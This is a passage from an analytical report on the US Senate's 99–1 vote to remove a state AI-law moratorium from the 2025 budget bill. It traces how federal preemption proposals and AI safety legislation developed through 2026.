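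He also had to consider the rest of the bill. Trump wanted to sign it by July 4, and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* reported that removing the moratorium resolved a major difficulty for some conservative Republicans. The House had passed its version by one vote, and Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had since said she would have voted no if she had known about the AI provision. If the provision had stayed in, the whole package could have failed when it went back to the House.

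A change of mind is the least likely explanation for Cruz's yes vote. About two weeks later, he told reporters that the moratorium would "absolutely" come back, according to The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation*.

### Why Tillis voted no

Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the section. Perrigo and Chow reported that his vote "may have been a mistake," citing one unnamed person "with knowledge of the matter." A mistake is believable, since it was after 4 a.m. and senators had been voting since the previous morning. But the source was not sure, and the source's position is unknown.

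Tillis later defended the moratorium. He told The Dispatch that a patchwork of state rules would be a "huge mistake" because "in China, they're not doing this on a province level." He argued that the Chinese Communist Party would step on the accelerator while the United States was "putting a little bit of water in our gas tank."

Tillis's no vote was more likely deliberate than accidental. It matched the opinion he gave two weeks later, in mid-July, when he agreed with the case for the moratorium. Senators can also ask for unanimous consent to correct a vote when the correction would not change the outcome, and the official tally is still 99–1. His later words do not quite prove that he meant to vote no on July 1, since a senator who had voted the wrong way by accident might rather defend the result than admit the error.

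Tillis was unusually free to vote as he chose. He had announced on Sunday that he would not seek reelection, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit." He also opposed the wider budget bill, as Brown and O'Brien noted, so he had little reason to help the party's leaders rid it of controversy. But his opposition to the bill doesn't by itself explain his vote to keep the moratorium, since Rand Paul and Susan Collins also opposed the bill and both voted to strike the moratorium.

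## How was the vote received, and what did it signal about preemption?

Opponents of the moratorium celebrated the vote on Tuesday morning. Ed Markey said in a release that it sent "a clear message" that Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires. Maria Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee release that senators had come together to say "we can't just run over good state consumer protection laws."

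Republicans outside the Senate also welcomed the vote. The Markup quoted Marjorie Taylor Greene: "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now." Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had led the Republican governors' letter against the moratorium, called the result "a monumental win for Republican Governors" and credited Blackburn with "leading the charge," Brown and O'Brien reported. Four leaders of the National Conference of State Legislatures, from Utah, Illinois, Montana and Rhode Island, said in a joint statement that states would "stay on the front lines" of AI policy, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium could return despite removal from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* (2025). The House accepted the Senate's version of the budget bill 218–214 on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

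Among advocates, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media complained that the moratorium would have constrained the states while "offering nothing in return at the federal level." In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025), Ben Winters concluded from the vote that "special interest groups cannot simply override public concerns with backroom deals." Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, saw "massive bipartisan opposition to letting AI companies run amok," a comment reprinted in the institute's *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025).

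Tegmark's institute is mostly concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, which had played little part in the public fight. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a blog post by another opponent with the same concerns, observed that the opposition that mattered came from Republicans, who talked about large technology companies, children, privacy and copyright.

The technology industry responded mostly through its trade groups and allies. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the moratorium as the top priority for large companies including Microsoft and Meta. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) quoted no technology company directly. In that article, Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, which Meta backs, predicted that American innovation would be "buried under a patchwork of red tape" and that China would benefit.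 Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association said startups now faced "an impossible environment for innovation."

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that California and New York would "now take the lead in shaping national AI policy," Route Fifty reported. He was partly right. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act, her state's AI safety bill, with verbatim language from California's SB 53, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. California did set the terms there, but the proposal would give two of the largest states the same rule rather than a patchwork.

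Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and another supporter of the moratorium, told Reason that its removal was disappointing but not surprising. He added that Congress still "has a job to do to establish a federal framework."

### Three readings of the margin

The simplest reading of the vote is that Congress rejected preemption. The best evidence is the 99–1 margin and the reaction of some of the losing side. Loesel (2025), in *The Senate Flashed a Yellow Light on AI*, argued for preemption but concluded that a similar proposal would be "dead on arrival" as a separate bill. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an originator of the moratorium idea called its defeat "a major turning point in U.S. technology policy." These concessions carry some weight because people who wanted the moratorium had little reason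 to exaggerate its defeat.

Blackburn's amendment gave senators a vote only on whether to delete one section, which offered no federal rules in place of the state laws it suspended. The result also doesn't show where Congress as a whole stood, because the House never voted on the moratorium by itself. It passed the budget bill once with the provision and once without it.

On a narrower reading, senators rejected preemption because no federal standard came with it. Blackburn gave this reason when she abandoned the compromise. In her July 7 article, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, she again called for "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety, digital imitations and privacy, and described the states as a testing ground whose best rules Congress could later adopt nationally.

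Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, took a similar position in StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025). With a good federal standard, he said, "perhaps there could have been a role for preempting" some state laws. Cantwell also said the vote left room for "a new federal framework," though she did not say it should override state law. This reading is limited because it depends on the few people who explained themselves, and most of the 99 senators did not.

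The third possibility is that senators were retreating after the outcome was known, so the margin is weak evidence of their views. Chilson, quoted in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, gave the most detailed account of this. He wrote that Republican leaders used the vote to reunite their members before final passage, after Blackburn's withdrawal had thrown them into disarray. He claimed the leaders wanted a 100–0 result partly to "send the signal that this wasn't the real count." Erwin, who like Chilson supported the moratorium, wrote in *The Senate misses its moment on AI* that the vote reflected "an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the broader package."

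Part of Chilson's account fits poorly with the record. Cruz had proposed a voice vote, so leaders probably did not plan a unanimous roll call from the start, though they may have settled on a unanimous vote once Blackburn requested a roll call. Supporters of the moratorium also had an interest in making the defeat look smaller.

Even so, people on the winning side said much the same. The blogger had opposed the moratorium but found Chilson credible and rewrote the post's ending to include his explanation. Steyer said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier. Kohler (2025) wrote in *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* that Congress had "very nearly" taken away the states' authority. That is a fair description of Sunday night, when the compromise still stood, but by Monday night at least six Republicans had publicly opposed the provision.

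Even if the margin was staged, the real opponents could have opposed the moratorium because it came without a federal standard, so both explanations could be true. The retreat is hard to reconcile only with the claim that 99 senators reject preemption on principle.

Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee that approved the original ban, wanted to try again. "We're still gonna work it," he said, according to Inside Privacy, but his statement doesn't show that he had the votes. Kohler thought a second attempt could come through another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise built around a federal framework, though he considered the compromise particularly unlikely.

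### The defense bill and the executive order

In late 2025 House Republicans considered adding a moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. The White House was pressing for a federal framework, and in November Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard." John Thune acknowledged the proposal was controversial and said the White House was looking for a version that "preserves states' rights," Fox News reported. House Republicans then backed away from the idea. The bill Congress passed dealt with how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

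The failure to add preemption to the defense bill is evidence against the idea that Congress was ready to override state AI laws despite the 99–1 vote. It is weaker evidence about Republican senators, because a defense bill can't pass the Senate by a simple majority through reconciliation, so supporters would have needed Democratic votes, and because neither chamber voted on the idea.

At the time, Fox News spoke to two Republican opponents, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson, and to a spokesperson for a third, Blackburn. Hawley welcomed the retreat but agreed that Congress should create one standard, starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. Blackburn's spokesperson said she wanted federal standards that protect children, consumers, creators and conservatives. So Hawley and Blackburn objected to the terms of preemption. Johnson doubted that Congress could write any framework he would be comfortable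 with and said that it should pass "a lot fewer laws."

The White House then acted without Congress. Fox News had described a draft executive order that would withhold some federal funding from states and have the Justice Department sue them over their AI laws. The final order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, kept both measures. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the remaining BEAD money, which revived the link to broadband funding that the Senate had deleted.

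An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration can sue, and it can attach conditions to funding where Congress has allowed it, but a general override requires a statute. The order called for a legislative proposal to preempt conflicting state laws, with an exception for child safety. The order is evidence of what the president wanted, but not direct evidence of how senators would vote.

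### Preemption with federal rules attached

On March 18, 2026, Blackburn released a discussion draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act to codify the order and create "a single federal rulebook for AI," according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 22 2026* (2026). By late April, she was announcing endorsements from conservative leaders, advocates for the creative community and child protection groups. She had said the Cruz compromise failed to protect these people.

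Her draft is the clearest evidence that the missing federal standard mattered. She sponsored the amendment to delete the moratorium, but she was willing to accept a single set of national rules if she thought they were good. The draft doesn't show that the other 98 senators who voted with her felt the same way.

The next proposal was a bipartisan House bill. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by two more members from each party, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would override for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still enforce laws on how people use or deploy AI, so Utah's disclosure rule, which the 2025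 moratorium would probably have suspended, would presumably survive.

In exchange, the draft would put federal duties on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. They would also have to explain how they secure unreleased models and respond to serious incidents. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

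Obernolte had championed the moratorium in 2025, as Erwin noted. A year later he offered a shorter, narrower pause with federal rules attached, so at least one leading supporter had responded to the complaint that states would get nothing in return. Trahan's involvement showed that some Democrats would consider such a trade.

Many of the moratorium's opponents still would not accept preemption, even with a federal standard. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum of state protection into a federal maximum. His group had already begun advertising in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." The Washington Examiner's *The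 pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. A federal standard was not enough by itself, because opponents also compared its protections with those that states would lose.

By September the Senate was holding its own negotiations. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill for the most advanced models. The bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

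Klobuchar, who cosponsored Blackburn's amendment in 2025, was now negotiating over a draft that included preemption. She insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cruz had moved from a bill that imposed no duties on AI companies to talks about one that could stop a product's release. Both changes fit the view that the lack of a federal standard was a large part of the problem in 2025.

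The evidence is limited, though, because the senators had published no text and Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. It was unclear how many state laws the bill would displace. Cruz described the talks as dealing with biological and nuclear threats, whereas in 2025 Blackburn had wanted laws on children's safety, digital imitations and privacy before she would accept preemption. A senator who voted to protect the ELVIS Act would not necessarily give it up in exchange for rules on biological weapons.

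### Federal rules without preemption

The most recent major proposals would leave stronger state laws in force. Transformer counted three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a federal regulator inside the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4. Trahan had backed a three-year preemption six months earlier.

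The SAFE AI Act is the most informative of the three because it has a Republican backer. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia released an outline of it on November 19 with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling." Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own."

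These sponsors want a national standard that still lets states go further, so the lack of federal rules was not their only objection to preemption. Maloy's position matches that of the Republican state officials who fought the moratorium in 2025. But most of the sponsors are Democrats, and neither chamber has voted on any of the three bills. Any of them would have to pass the Senate, where Thune and Cruz have been negotiating over a bill that would override state laws.
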